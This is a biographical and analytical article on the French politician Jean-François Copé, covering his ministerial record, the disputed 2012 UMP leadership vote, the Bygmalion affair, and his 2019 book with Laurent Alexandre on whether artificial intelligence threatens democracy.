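# Jean-François Copé: his political career and his 2019 book on artificial intelligence and democracy

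## Who is Jean-François Copé, and how did he reach government?

Jean-François Copé is a French conservative politician and business lawyer, born on 5 May 1964 in Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris. He is mayor of Meaux, a city east of Paris. In the 2000s he was government spokesman and budget minister, and from 2012 to 2014 he led the UMP, then the main party of the French centre right. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are most likely to know him from *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* ("Will AI also kill democracy?"), a book he published in January 2019 with the surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre. The World Policy Conference, an annual forum on international affairs, mentions his "particular interest" in the subject in its speaker note, *Jean-François Copé*. For most of his career, though, he dealt with public finance, local government and party politics.

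### The institutions behind the career

The École nationale d'administration (ENA) trained France's senior civil servants until the state replaced it in 2022. Many graduates moved from the ministries into politics, and four of the eight presidents of the Fifth Republic studied there.

Copé took the same route and became a deputy, an elected member of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament. Each deputy represents one constituency. If no candidate wins a majority in the first round, the top two advance to a second, and any other candidate who won the votes of at least an eighth of registered voters may also stand. A deputy who joins the government must give up the seat to a substitute.

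Until 2017, a French deputy could also serve as mayor, a practice known as *cumul des mandats*, or multiple office-holding. Defenders argued that it kept national politicians in touch with local concerns, while critics said nobody could do both jobs properly. Copé held both offices for years. In his declaration of interests to the HATVP, which monitors the interests of French public officials, he listed a deputy's seat from 2012 to 2016, when he was also mayor.

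His party has changed its name twice. It was Jacques Chirac's Rassemblement pour la République (RPR) until 2002, when it absorbed much of the smaller centre right and became the Union pour un mouvement populaire (UMP). It has been called Les Républicains since 2015.

### From ENA to Meaux

Copé studied at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and graduated from ENA in 1989. The date of his first degree is uncertain. The World Policy Conference's *Jean-François Copé* (2019) gives 1987, while the World Economic Forum's *Jean-François Copé* gives 1985. The earlier year fits better because it leaves time for the military service he did before ENA.

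Copé began his career at the Caisse des dépôts, a state institution that invests savings and finances public projects. He stayed there until 1993, according to the World Policy Conference's *Jean-François Copé* (2022). According to Speakers Academy's *Jean François Copé*, a speakers' agency biography, he was chief of staff to the president of Crédit local de France, a bank for local authorities that had grown out of the Caisse, from 1990 to 1993. Crédit local merged with a Belgian bank to form Dexia only in 1996, so some accounts are wrong to place him at Dexia in those years. He sat on Dexia's supervisory board from 2000 to 2002. Alongside these jobs, he taught local finance at Sciences Po and published a textbook on it, *Finances locales*, in 1990.

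Politics became Copé's main occupation in 1993, when he joined Chirac's economic think tank and became chief of staff to Roger Romani, the minister for relations with the Senate in Édouard Balladur's government. Chirac and Balladur belonged to the same party but ran against each other for president in 1995. Copé backed Chirac, who won, and all of Copé's later government posts came during Chirac's presidency.

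That June he became mayor of Meaux at 31, although some accounts give his age as 35. The mistake probably comes from the publisher's summary of his 1999 memoir of the job, *Ce que je n'ai pas appris à l'ENA* ("What I did not learn at ENA"). The summary describes him as a 35-year-old mayor who had already been in office for more than four years.

He entered parliament the same year as deputy for the 5th constituency of Seine-et-Marne, the department that includes Meaux, after the sitting member joined the government. When Chirac called an early election in 1997, Copé stood instead in the 6th constituency, around Meaux. He led the first round with 28.7 per cent, ahead of the Socialist Nicole Bricq and Marie-Christine Arnautu of the far-right National Front. All three advanced to the second round, which Bricq won with 44.1 per cent to Copé's 40.7, a margin of 1,654 votes. Arnautu received 7,478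 votes.

While out of parliament, he went back to the Caisse des dépôts until 1999 and taught public finance as an associate professor at Paris VIII University. By 2001 he had risen to deputy secretary-general of the RPR, in charge of its programme for a return to power. In 2002 he faced Bricq again, this time without a third candidate in the second round. He won 24,349 votes, or 59.05 per cent, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Législatives 2002*. He kept the constituency until 2017, though as a minister he could not sit for it between 2002 and 2007.

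### The record in Meaux

Meaux has about 50,000 inhabitants, according to the World Economic Forum. Copé's priorities there were urban renewal and security, according to his speaker biography from the World Policy Conference. The biography gives no budget, crime figures or count of homes demolished or rebuilt, so it is evidence of his aims but not of how far he achieved them. Voters re-elected him in 2001, 2008 and 2014, which suggests local support but does not show how well the renewal programme worked.

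Copé stepped down as mayor when he joined the government in 2002, but stayed on as a deputy mayor. Ange Anziani succeeded him and resigned in 2005, and Copé became mayor again that December, while still a minister. Since 2003 he has also presided over the Pays de Meaux, the body through which the city and its neighbours run shared services.

In June 2024, after a report from the anti-corruption association Anticor, the Paris prosecutor's office opened a preliminary investigation into whether Copé had used municipal vehicles for purposes outside his duties as mayor. A preliminary investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

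### Five years in government

Copé was the French government's spokesman from 2002 to 2007, under two prime ministers. The spokesman explains cabinet decisions to the press and has no department of his own, so Copé always held a second post.

| Dates | Post held alongside that of spokesman | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 to March 2004 | Secretary of state for relations with Parliament | Jean-Pierre Raffarin |
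| March to November 2004 | Minister delegate for the interior | Jean-Pierre Raffarin |
| November 2004 to mid-2005 | Minister delegate for the budget and budget reform | Jean-Pierre Raffarin |
| Mid-2005 to May 2007 | Minister delegate for the budget and state reform | Dominique de Villepin |

A minister delegate works under a full minister. In Copé's last two posts, this was the minister for the economy, so the short form "budget minister" slightly overstates his rank.

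Copé replaced Dominique Bussereau as budget minister in November 2004, although some accounts date the change to May 2005. Agence Europe (2004) reported on 30 November 2004 that Nicolas Sarkozy had become head of the UMP, Hervé Gaymard had taken over the economy ministry, Bussereau had replaced Gaymard at agriculture, and Copé had replaced Bussereau. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2004) lists Copé as minister for the budget and budget reform in the transcript for 9 December of that year. His title changed in mid-2005, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2005) lists him as minister for the budget and state reform in the transcript for 5 July.

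At a hearing in January 2006 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2006), Copé put the 2005 state deficit at €43.5 billion, below the €45.1 billion Parliament had voted for. Spending was €21 million below the ceiling, after he froze several billion euros of credits early in the year and cancelled more than €6 billion in all. The Socialist deputy Didier Migaud replied that the deficit had barely moved since 2004, that debt was still rising, and that the result was due to accounting devices. He cited a one-off payment from the electricity company EDF and a new rule that made the largest companies pay more of their profits tax in advance.

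By Copé's own figures, that rule raised €2.3 billion. Without it, the deficit would have been about €45.8 billion, above the target. Gilles Carrez, the finance committee's rapporteur and an ally of the government, estimated that the rule cut the deficit by only €1 billion, in which case the government would have met the target without it. Copé answered that the EDF payment had matched the forecast and that the government had held spending steady since 2002, after adjusting for inflation.

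People also disagreed over who gained from his tax policy. The 2006 budget capped a household's direct taxes at 60 per cent of its income, at an estimated cost of €400 million. The trade-union periodical Analyses et documents économiques (2006) noted that the refunds would arrive in early 2007, just before the elections.

### Audits of the state

Copé's most distinctive project as minister was a programme of "modernisation audits", which began in October 2005. He told the Assemblée nationale, in *Question au Gouvernement n° 2241*, that the government would "lift the bonnet" and look at how each ministry's main procedures worked. The budget ministry and the ministry under review chose each topic together. A team of state inspectors, sometimes with private consultants, then had two or three months to assess cost and quality and propose changes. The government promised to publish the reports,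 but each ministry decided what to do with the advice.

The programme grew quickly. The ministry's reply to Cinieri's *Question écrite n° 110374* (2006), a deputy's written question, lists 17 audits covering €1 billion of spending in the first wave and, a year later, 127 audits covering more than €120 billion. Copé, however, had told the January hearing that the first wave covered €20 billion. By March 2007, 150 audits covered €140 billion, according to the reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 103605*.

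Copé said that the audits had identified €3 billion of potential productivity gains over three years. He also attributed a cut of 15,000 civil service posts in 2007 to the audits, falling pupil numbers and performance contracts. The best check on these claims is *Rapport d'information sur la réforme de l'État et les audits de modernisation*, written for the Senate finance committee by its chairman, Jean Arthuis (2006). Arthuis approved of the method and of putting the budget and state reform under one minister, but he was less sure of the savings. Fewer than half of the audits included a figure for savings. The published figures added up to about €1 billion, and a review of state purchasing promised another €1.3 billion at most. Arthuis attributed the remaining €700 million or so partly to audits without figures and partly to political will.

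Arthuis also found that the government had put no results online as of October 2006. The ministry published a progress table soon afterwards. In January, Copé had promised reviews modelled on those of Canada, which in the 1990s re-examined what its government should be doing at all. Arthuis's larger objection was that the French audits only tidied up structures and procedures, so they could not by themselves bring down public debt.

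Some of the gains were still real. The justice ministry cut the price of each DNA test by 30 to 60 per cent by making laboratories compete for the work, according to the ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 105462*. Arthuis recorded a steeper fall, from €300 to €60 a test.

### Tax returns and online government

Copé's work on digital matters also dates from these years, and it concerned administrative computing rather than artificial intelligence. He inherited online tax filing, which began in 2002, according to a later reply to the Assemblée nationale. In 2005, 3.7 million households filed online, encouraged by a €20 tax reduction, and the system repeatedly failed.

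One of the first audits dealt with the problem. Engineers raised the site's capacity from about 6,000 returns an hour to 25,000, and the site began to show users when traffic was lightest. In 2006 it took 5.7 million returns without overloading. Each online return saved tax officials about six minutes. But at a Senate hearing that Arthuis chaired, the inspector Pierre Lepetit valued the direct savings at €35 million, while the forecast cost of the €20 reduction was €105 million.

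The pre-filled return was more clearly Copé's own achievement. Tax officials tested it in 2005 in one department, Ille-et-Vilaine in Brittany, and extended it to the whole country in 2006. They printed salaries, pensions and benefits on the form in advance, so many people only had to check and sign it. Copé presented the change to deputies as customer service, arguing in the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 2420* that a taxpayer is a "client" of the state.

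The operation required matching almost 94 million pieces of data from 2 million employers and social funds to 34 million households. The ministry reported in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 107374* that 84 per cent of taxpayers had left the printed amounts unchanged, and it treated this as a measure of accuracy. This measure is generous, since taxpayers who overlook an error, or profit from it, will not correct it either. Before the launch, another deputy, François Cornut-Gentille, had raised the concern in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 80823* that a form gathering so much information from employers and social funds might threaten privacy.

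On Copé's initiative, according to a ministerial reply to the Assemblée nationale, the government also merged the four bodies responsible for this work into a single directorate for modernising the state at the end of 2005. Nearly 60 per cent of the directorate's operating budget for 2007 went to electronic administration. Its plans included putting 600 official forms online from early 2007 and opening a portal a year later where citizens could store their documents, according to the ministry's answer to Garrigue's *Question écrite n° 102796* (2006).

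### Leading the UMP deputies

Sarkozy won the presidency in May 2007 and Copé left the government. In June he held his constituency in the first round with 54 per cent of the vote. He was president of the UMP group in the Assembly from 27 June 2007 to 23 November 2010, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Fiche nominative de Jean-François Copé* (2012). For most of this time he was also mayor of Meaux and a lawyer at the firm Gide Loyrette Nouel.

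In an interview with *Le Monde*, Roger's *M. Copé : "Nous pouvons améliorer, mais pas revenir sur les engagements"* (2007), Copé described a group president's job as delivering votes for the government while keeping the loyalty of the deputies who cast them. He wanted the group to support Sarkozy's reforms fully and every member to find a place in it. Deputies could improve Sarkozy's commitments, he said, but not go back on them.

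In December 2009 he and colleagues also introduced a bill on gender balance on company boards, which became law in January 2011. In February 2010 he proposed a ban on covering the face in public places and on the street. France adopted such a ban that October, but through a separate government bill. He had earlier chaired the special committee on the reform of public broadcasting.

Technology hardly appears in this record. Copé asked the government 19 oral questions between 2007 and 2012, on subjects from pensions and the public debt to milk prices, and none concerned digital policy. The closest he came was the debate on online gambling in March 2010. That November he became secretary-general of the UMP, and six days later he stepped down as leader of its deputies.

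## How did he win and lose the leadership of his party?

Copé became secretary-general of the UMP on 17 November 2010. The party had no president while Sarkozy was head of state, and under its rules the secretary-general led a collective leadership, so Copé ran the UMP through the elections of 2012. Sarkozy lost the presidency to the Socialist François Hollande that May, and the party lost its majority in the National Assembly in June. With Sarkozy no longer head of state, the UMP needed a president again.

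His main rival was François Fillon, who had been Sarkozy's prime minister for five years. They had already clashed over the far right during the local elections of March 2011. Copé defended Sarkozy's line that UMP voters should back neither side where a Socialist faced the National Front, while Fillon favoured voting against the National Front.

### The unapologetic right

To stand for the party presidency, a candidate needed the signatures of 7,924 members, or 3 per cent of the total, from at least ten departments. Several former ministers dropped out or fell short, which left Copé and Fillon. Fillon led comfortably in polls of UMP sympathisers, and most of the party's members of parliament supported him, but only paid-up party members could vote. Copé presented himself to them as the activists' candidate against the party "barons". He stayed on as secretary-general during the campaign,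 so he still controlled the party machinery.

Copé's slogan was the *droite décomplexée*, or unapologetic right, and he published a manifesto under that name in the autumn of 2012. He argued that conservatives had let the left make them ashamed of their views. He said he would join street demonstrations against the Socialist government, an idea Fillon rejected. The two men differed more in tone than in programme. The moderate former prime minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin backed Copé, while Fillon's supporters included Éric Ciotti, who would later ally himself with the far right.

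A passage in Copé's manifesto caused the sharpest dispute of the campaign. He wrote that an "anti-white racism" was growing in some urban neighbourhoods, where people, some of them French citizens, despised others as "Gauls" because of their religion, skin colour or origins. When the passage caused an outcry in late September, he stood by it. He said he was deliberately breaking a taboo because some people lived with this hostility and silence made it worse, and he cited his experience as mayor of Meaux.

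Critics on the left replied that he had taken the expression from the National Front, which had used it for years, and that it equated insults in the street with the discrimination minorities face when looking for work or housing. Marine Le Pen, the National Front's leader, accused him of cynicism. Copé's defence addresses only part of this criticism. The kind of hostility he described can exist without being comparable in scale to discrimination in hiring, and a mayor's impressions cannot show how common it is.

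He weakened his case in October by telling a story in which thugs snatched a boy's *pain au chocolat* outside school and told him that nobody eats during Ramadan. Opponents pointed out that Ramadan had fallen in the summer holidays that year.

### The vote of 18 November 2012

Party members voted on 18 November in their local federations. Turnout was high, at about 54 per cent. Both camps soon alleged irregularities and fraud, and both candidates declared victory that night, within 20 minutes of each other.

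A day later, the commission in charge of the vote announced that Copé had won by 98 votes out of almost 175,000. Fillon at first conceded, but on 21 November his team said that the commission had left out the votes of three overseas federations, and that with them he was ahead by 26. Alain Juppé, a former prime minister and the party's first president, agreed to mediate on 23 November, but the mediation failed within two days. Fillon announced that he would have the ballots seized to prevent tampering, and threatened to go to court.

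On 26 November the party's appeals commission, led by a close supporter of Copé, ruled in Copé's favour. It added the missing votes from Mayotte and from Wallis and Futuna, but cancelled the results of three polling stations that had favoured Fillon, two in Nice and one in New Caledonia. Compared with the first count, Fillon lost 1,331 votes and Copé lost 477.

| Count | Copé | Fillon | Copé's lead | Copé's share |
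|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral commission, 19 November | 87,388 | 87,290 | 98 | 50.03% |
| Appeals commission, 26 November | 86,911 | 85,959 | 952 | 50.28% |

Two percentages therefore circulate for Copé's share of the vote. He first became president with 50.03 per cent, and the party's final figure was 50.28 per cent. Neither reliably shows what the members wanted, because the first count was incomplete and the larger margin in the second depended on cancellations decided by a body under one of Copé's allies.

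The crisis continued after the ruling. On 27 November, 72 deputies who supported Fillon formed a separate group in the National Assembly. In response, Copé withdrew his agreement to a referendum on whether to vote again, which Sarkozy had suggested and he had just accepted. He then proposed to cut his term to two years, ending in November 2014. Fillon wanted an earlier election, and so did some UMP politicians who had backed neither man.

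In December, Copé agreed to a new election and a change in the party's rules, and Fillon agreed to dissolve his group. In January 2013 the party divided its senior posts between the two camps. Fillon's running mates, Laurent Wauquiez and Valérie Pécresse, served as vice-president and secretary-general alongside Copé's running mates. In June 2013 members voted to drop the new election, and Copé kept the presidency.

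### Bygmalion

Copé held the leadership for less than another year. On 27 February 2014 the magazine *Le Point* accused him of giving the party's events work to Bygmalion, a company run by friends, and of overpaying it. The magazine put the payments at €8 million. Two of Copé's former aides had founded the company. Copé denied the accusation, said he was the victim of a manhunt, and sued in early March.

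A different and more serious affair emerged in May. French law capped a presidential candidate's spending at €22.5 million in 2012, and Sarkozy's campaign had spent almost twice that. To hide the excess, the organisers had Bygmalion's events subsidiary bill the UMP for fictitious party conventions, when the money had paid for Sarkozy's rallies. *Le Point* had described the party as overcharged by its leader's friends, but the later evidence suggested that the party had been paying Sarkozy's campaign bills.

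Both versions implicated people around Copé. On 26 May Jérôme Lavrilleux, his chief of staff and a deputy director of Sarkozy's campaign, admitted on television that campaign costs had gone through the party's accounts, but said that Copé had not known. The admission came a day after the National Front had beaten the UMP into second place in the European elections. On 27 May, under pressure from the party's other leaders, Copé announced that he would resign. His resignation took effect on 15 June, and Juppé, Raffarin and Fillon became joint interim leaders.

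Investigating judges questioned Copé in February 2016 and made him a *témoin assisté*, or assisted witness, a status between ordinary witness and person under formal investigation. Judges cannot send an assisted witness to trial without first placing him under formal investigation, which they never did with Copé. In February 2017 an investigating judge ordered a trial for Sarkozy and 13 others, including Lavrilleux and the founders of Bygmalion. Copé was not among them. The court convicted all 14 in 2021, and Sarkozy's conviction became final in November 2025.

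AgoraVox's *Le bon sens de Jean-François Copé* (2026), an opinion piece on a citizen-journalism site, describes Copé as cleared by the courts and his fall as unjust. Saying the courts cleared him is fair shorthand, but he was never charged, so no court acquitted him. Whether his fall was unjust is a political question, because he led the party when it paid the false invoices, and a leader can be held responsible for that even if he didn't know about them.

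### The 2016 primary and the return to Meaux

In May 2012, Copé called for an open primary to choose the party's next presidential candidate, describing it as an obvious step. According to AgoraVox, he then saw himself as the future candidate and even as a future president. The primary took place in November 2016, and he came last of seven candidates with 0.3 per cent of the vote. Fillon, whom he had beaten four years earlier, came first.

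The result does not mean that Copé's ideas had lost their appeal. Fillon won on a firmly conservative platform, and Sarkozy, who competed for much the same voters, took about a fifth of the vote. The electorate had also changed since 2012, when only party members could take part. In 2016 any voter could take part by paying €2 and signing a statement of support for the values of the right and centre. In the second round Copé backed Juppé, the more moderate of the two finalists, who lost heavily to Fillon.

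When the ban on multiple office-holding took effect in June 2017, Copé chose to remain mayor of Meaux and gave up his seat in the National Assembly, which Jean-François Parigi held for Les Républicains. Copé also had a career as a lawyer. He declared to the HATVP gross earnings from legal work of €541,555 in 2012, the year of the leadership contest, and €53,538 in 2014. He had left the roll of the Paris bar at his own request in June 2013, and rejoined it eight days after his party presidency ended. He worked at the firm Stehlin et associés from October 2017 to May 2020.

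AgoraVox finds him franker in the media since he stopped aiming at the presidency, and slightly more likeable.

### The inquiry into municipal cars

The 2024 preliminary investigation into Copé's use of municipal vehicles also concerns his divided working life. It stems from an April 2022 audit by the regional chamber of accounts, which checks local authorities' finances. According to Le Courrier de Guadeloupe's *Copé (LR) visé par une enquête pour son utilisation des véhicules municipaux* (2024), the auditors found that until 2022 he used a city car and two drivers to travel daily between Meaux and his home in Paris, without the council's authorisation. This cost the city €126,000 a year between 2018 and 2020.

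The auditors raised two problems, the missing authorisation and the purpose of the journeys. Copé told them, and later Agence France-Presse, that he had not known he needed a council vote between 2016 and 2022, and that he corrected the mistake as soon as he learned of it. The auditors also said he had not shown that his duties as mayor justified all the journeys, and wondered whether some had taken him to television studios or to his legal work. Copé replied that he had used the car and drivers strictly for his work as mayor.

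In explaining the missing vote, Copé admitted an administrative error. The purpose of the trips matters more for a criminal case, and until investigators establish where the car went, there is only his account against the auditors' doubts. Anticor referred the matter to prosecutors in February 2023, alleging embezzlement of public funds, and a police unit that specialises in corruption and tax fraud took on the inquiry. In November 2024 Copé said that everything was transparent and that he was waiting calmly for the outcome. André Moukhine-Fortier, an opposition leader on the council, replied that nobody is above the law and that he himself walks to the town hall. Since then there has been no public sign of a charge or a decision to close the case.

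Copé was still mayor of Meaux in autumn 2026 despite the inquiry. France had held municipal elections on 15 and 22 March that year, according to the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Municipales 2026* (2026). A newly elected council chooses its mayor afresh, so he must have kept the support of a majority of councillors.

### Between the far right and the far left

In national politics, Copé now supports other candidates. In February 2025 he endorsed Bruno Retailleau, then interior minister, for the presidency of Les Républicains, calling him the only candidate able to embody a return to order. Retailleau had backed Fillon in 2012. The post was open because the previous president, Ciotti, had split from most of the party in 2024 by allying with the Rassemblement national (RN), known as the National Front until 2018. Retailleau won and is now the party's candidate for the 2027 presidential election.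 He finds some common ground with the RN on public order but has ruled out serving in an RN government, according to RTL's *Ce projet n'est pas le bon pour la France* (2026).

Copé attacks both extremes. RTL's *Les chauffer et créer de l'agitation* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 he accused La France insoumise, Jean-Luc Mélenchon's radical left party, of manipulating pupils during protests outside secondary schools. In the same interview he was more cautious about Jordan Bardella, the RN's president. The news site Mediapart had attributed remarks to Bardella that Copé treated as extremely serious, but he said he was waiting for the site's proof.

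On 1 November he told the news channel BFMTV that France was caught in a trap, with the far right and the far left closing on it like a jaw. He blamed President Emmanuel Macron, arguing that governing from the centre blurs the difference between right and left, so voters who want a real alternative turn to the extremes. This is close to his 2012 case for an unapologetic right, and both arguments appeal to conservatives because they make a more distinct right the remedy. But his argument does not easily explain why the National Front came first in the 2014 European elections, three years before Macron took power, when the Socialists governed and Copé himself led a combative opposition.

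He also applies the warning to his own side. Also on BFMTV, he called David Lisnard, the mayor of Cannes and another presidential candidate, a populist because of his attitude to Ciotti and the RN. Grimal (2026) published a rebuttal on 16 November in *Jean-François Copé qualifie David Lisnard de populiste*. A week later, according to RTL's *Qu'on se rappelle qu'il est allié à Ciotti* (2026), opponents of Lisnard's re-election as head of the national association of mayors were using the link with Ciotti against him too.

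## How did he come to write about AI, and what did he argue?

Three years before the AI book, Copé wrote about digital technology as a political problem in *Le sursaut français* ("The French awakening"), published by Stock in 2016. The book ended eighteen months of silence after he lost the UMP presidency. According to a review in the journal Revue Politique et Parlementaire, the prologue describes the party meeting that forced him out as an "execution". The rest is about a wider malaise in France, including the public's distrust of politicians.

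People Copé met around the country told him that others singled them out for blame, and he noticed that each group in turn blamed another. They all believed that politicians of left and right could not get results. Copé traced the malaise to two simultaneous changes, the spread of digital technology and the rise of a world with several centres of power. He argued that together these had changed people's relationship to work, health, religion, the state and the news, and that France had panicked while many other countries adapted.

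His remedies were mostly economic and administrative. He wanted to hold referendums inside companies, end jobs for life in the civil service, give everyone a business registration number from the age of 16, and govern by ordinance, which lets ministers make law without a full parliamentary debate. None of the remedies in the review would regulate a technology. In 2016 Copé saw digital change as a shock France had to adapt to, but by 2019 he was arguing that politics had to control the technology itself.

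### The French debate of 2018 and 2019

In those three years the French state had taken an interest in AI. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and member of the National Assembly for Macron's party, to propose a national strategy. Villani and a small team worked on it until March 2018. Macron then promised €1.5 billion for AI.

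Parliament's science office compared that sum with a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing $13.5 billion over three years. The comparison is rough. According to the office's minutes, published by the Assemblée nationale, the French figure covered only the extra spending under the new strategy, not the research France was already funding.

The yellow vest protests began in November 2018 over a fuel tax and grew into a revolt over living costs and the remoteness of those in power. Macron responded on 15 January 2019 with a national consultation, the *Grand débat*, which drew more than two million contributions in under three months, according to the Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2025), a think tank close to the Socialists. The AI book came out two weeks after the consultation opened.

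### Two authors and two texts

JC Lattès published Alexandre and Copé's *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?*, a 150-page paperback, on 30 January 2019. Alexandre wrote one text, in which he accuses politicians of failing to face AI, and Copé replied in another.

Laurent Alexandre is a urological surgeon who co-founded Doctissimo, a popular French health website. He too graduated from ENA, according to *La guerre des intelligences*, Agence Europe's review of his book of the same name. European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* mentions his interest in transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology. Much of his early writing on AI concerned medicine. In *La France a lancé une plateforme d'exploitation des données de santé*, an interview for doctors in Le Quotidien du Médecin, he forecast that AI would soon compete with radiologists but said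 it could not yet match a general practitioner because it lacked memory and breadth.

By 2018 he was also a commentator on geopolitics. Interviewed by Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, he harshly criticized how far Europe had fallen behind in AI and robotics. He has addressed politically varied audiences. In 2018 and 2019 he appeared several times in *The Progressive Post*, the magazine of the social-democratic think tank FEPS. The Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025), which is linked to the Rassemblement national's group in the European Parliament, published a talk of his on ChatGPT.

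It is unclear how Copé and Alexandre came to work together, as neither man explains it in any known interview. They went to the same school, and Lattès had already published Alexandre, but neither fact shows who approached whom, or why.

### Alexandre's indictment

According to the publisher's summary, Alexandre argues that the internet, once expected to spread democracy, has become a tool of disinformation and police control. He says power now lies with Washington and the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) and with the Chinese Communist Party and the BATX (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi). He calls the new economy, built on knowledge, AI and large stores of data, "cognitive capitalism". He argues that it will change the ranking of nations, that Europe is in danger, that France is not reacting, and that politicians are to blame.

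Alexandre set out the reasoning that spring in *The Progressive Post*. In *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie* (Alexandre, 2019), he calls AI a cluster bomb for liberal democracy. The magazine also published the article in English as *Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy*. It is short and contains no data, but each of its claims makes the next more likely.

Alexandre first argues that AI is arriving together with gene editing, embryo selection and new ways of reading and influencing the brain, and that lawmakers who need time to build a consensus cannot regulate so many shocks at once. The sociologist Dominique Boullier has since reached a similar view by a more academic route. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2026), the central subject of his *Déshumanités numériques* (2025) is the gap between technological acceleration and society's ability to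 understand and regulate it. The reviewer adds that language models had advanced sharply again in the ten months since the book appeared. Alexandre writes as though slow lawmaking were the same as none, but a parliament that falls behind a technology can sometimes catch up.

Copé argues that power is moving to whoever owns the technology. Private companies own cyberspace, so democratic states lose sovereignty there, and the companies' growing political influence amounts to an "invisible" coup d'état. AI also relies on data about personal behaviour, which favours the big platforms and, even more, a Chinese state that watches its citizens closely. He concludes that authoritarian regimes have an economic and organisational advantage for the first time in modern history.

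Much of this conclusion rests on his claim that developers build AI almost exclusively from behavioural data. That was a fair description of the systems that targeted advertising and ranked news feeds in 2019, but today's language models learn mostly from text, much of it published openly on the web, so a government does not need to spy on its population to train one. Alexandre's worry about the concentration of power still holds, since only a few companies can afford the computing involved, but his reason for expecting dictatorships to win is much weaker.

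He then argues that AI increases inequality by giving a large advantage to people with what he calls strong conceptual intelligence, who can manage the complicated world it creates. A few people, companies and cities win, and many lose. Schools make this worse by steering children towards the jobs most at risk, which he says will produce plenty of yellow vest protesters in France. The losers turn against elites and experts, and some turn to conspiracy theories and populism.

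Copé treated the yellow vest protests as a forecast of AI's effects, and he did so again in a later interview, Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*. He predicted that AI would soon overtake the human brain and push much of the population to the margins, in a gigantic "gilet-jaunisation". The protests are poor evidence for this, because the demonstrators of 2018 were angry about fuel prices, taxes and purchasing power, and few had lost a job to a machine.

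Alexandre argues that populism in turn weakens regulation further. Only brilliant politicians could regulate AI, he writes, but populist voters demand lower pay for ministers and senior officials, so the digital giants can hire the most able people away from the state. This is the most original and least supported part of his case. Pay surely affects who goes into public service, but he gives no evidence that populism has widened the pay gap, or that better-paid ministers regulate technology better.

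His remedies are thin by comparison. He thinks taxes, competition law and patents no longer work in cognitive capitalism, and he expects the long-term planning of Chinese-style "techtatorships" to outdo a liberal democracy in crisis. He wants France to spend as much on research into teaching as on the fight against cancer, to narrow differences in intellectual ability, which he says education has never been shown to raise. That claim goes too far, because extra years of schooling do raise intelligence test scores, though modestly. He has since become harsher. In 21News' *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview about a later book, he accused universities of sending young people to the slaughter and recommended self-teaching and very short courses.

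Above all, Alexandre wants a new political elite that understands the technology. Although he has contempt for politicians, he does not propose to do without them. He thinks saving democracy will take decades and will mean changing how it works.

### Copé's answer

The only public account of Copé's half of the book is the summary from its publisher, Lattès, which covers it in four sentences. According to the summary, he answers Alexandre's fears and denunciations by arguing that politics must become more important than ever. Human beings are acquiring a "demiurgic" power to remake nature and themselves, and politics must regulate that power and so decide the future of humanity. The summary concludes that saving humanity requires saving politics.

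In its summary, Lattès promises "precise" initiatives at every level on genetic manipulation, embryo selection, AI, and the fusion of neurons and transistors, or joining brains to machines. It does not say what the initiatives are, so it is unclear from the summary whether Copé wanted to ban brain implants or license them, whether he wanted a French authority or a European treaty, or how he would have paid for any of it.

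Three of the four fields in the summary concern the human body, and the other is AI. The list follows Alexandre's concerns more than the jobs, tax or public services that a former budget minister might have been expected to concentrate on. In the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire* interview, Alexandre says parents will accept brain implants and embryo selection once AI threatens their children's prospects. On this evidence, Copé adopted most of Alexandre's picture of the future but disagreed about what politics could do with it.

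Even on that point, Alexandre and Copé disagree less than the format of accusation and reply suggests. Both think the changes are enormous and that politics has to respond. Alexandre blames politicians, and Copé himself had written in 2016 that the public thought them incapable. But Alexandre wants different people in charge, while Copé, as Lattès presents him, wants politics to do more.

### Can politics still regulate?

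Alexandre's main argument is that democracies are too slow and too short of talent to regulate AI, and that AI itself is making them weaker. Replying that politics must regulate AI does not answer him, because it doesn't show that democracies can. Copé may give evidence in the book that states are able to do it, but in the publisher's account of his argument he assumes it.

Embryo selection is the best evidence Copé could have used that a democracy can limit a powerful technology. French law restricted it long before 2019, and those limits have largely held. Doctors may test embryos before implantation only in certain cases, chiefly where parents risk passing on a serious and incurable genetic disease, and the civil code forbids eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of people.

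However, according to a record published by the Assemblée nationale, a speaker at a bioethics hearing in the 2017–2018 session warned that embryo testing already allowed the kind of selection that French and international texts officially prohibit. He cited a 2009 observation by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that eugenics can result from state policy but also from many separate decisions by parents who want a "perfect child". A constitution can stop a government from imposing eugenics, but Alexandre expects parents to drive the change, and they are harder to stop, especially when they can travel to a clinic abroad.

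The charge that France was not reacting to AI was already too strong in January 2019. The Villani mission had reported and the government had committed money. The day after the book came out, the Senate registered a report on European AI strategy by Gattolin, Kern and colleagues (2019), *Rapport d'information sur la stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle*. But reports and research budgets show only that politicians were paying attention, not that they could make Google or Tencent do anything.

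The European Union's AI Act is a better test, and it partly supports both men. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models that the Commission had not foreseen in its proposal. That delay closely matches the lag Alexandre described, but the legislators did add the rules, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. So democracies can still make binding law for the largest technology companies, seven years after Alexandre wrote that the usual tools had stopped working. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether democracies can enforce the law against companies that move this fast.

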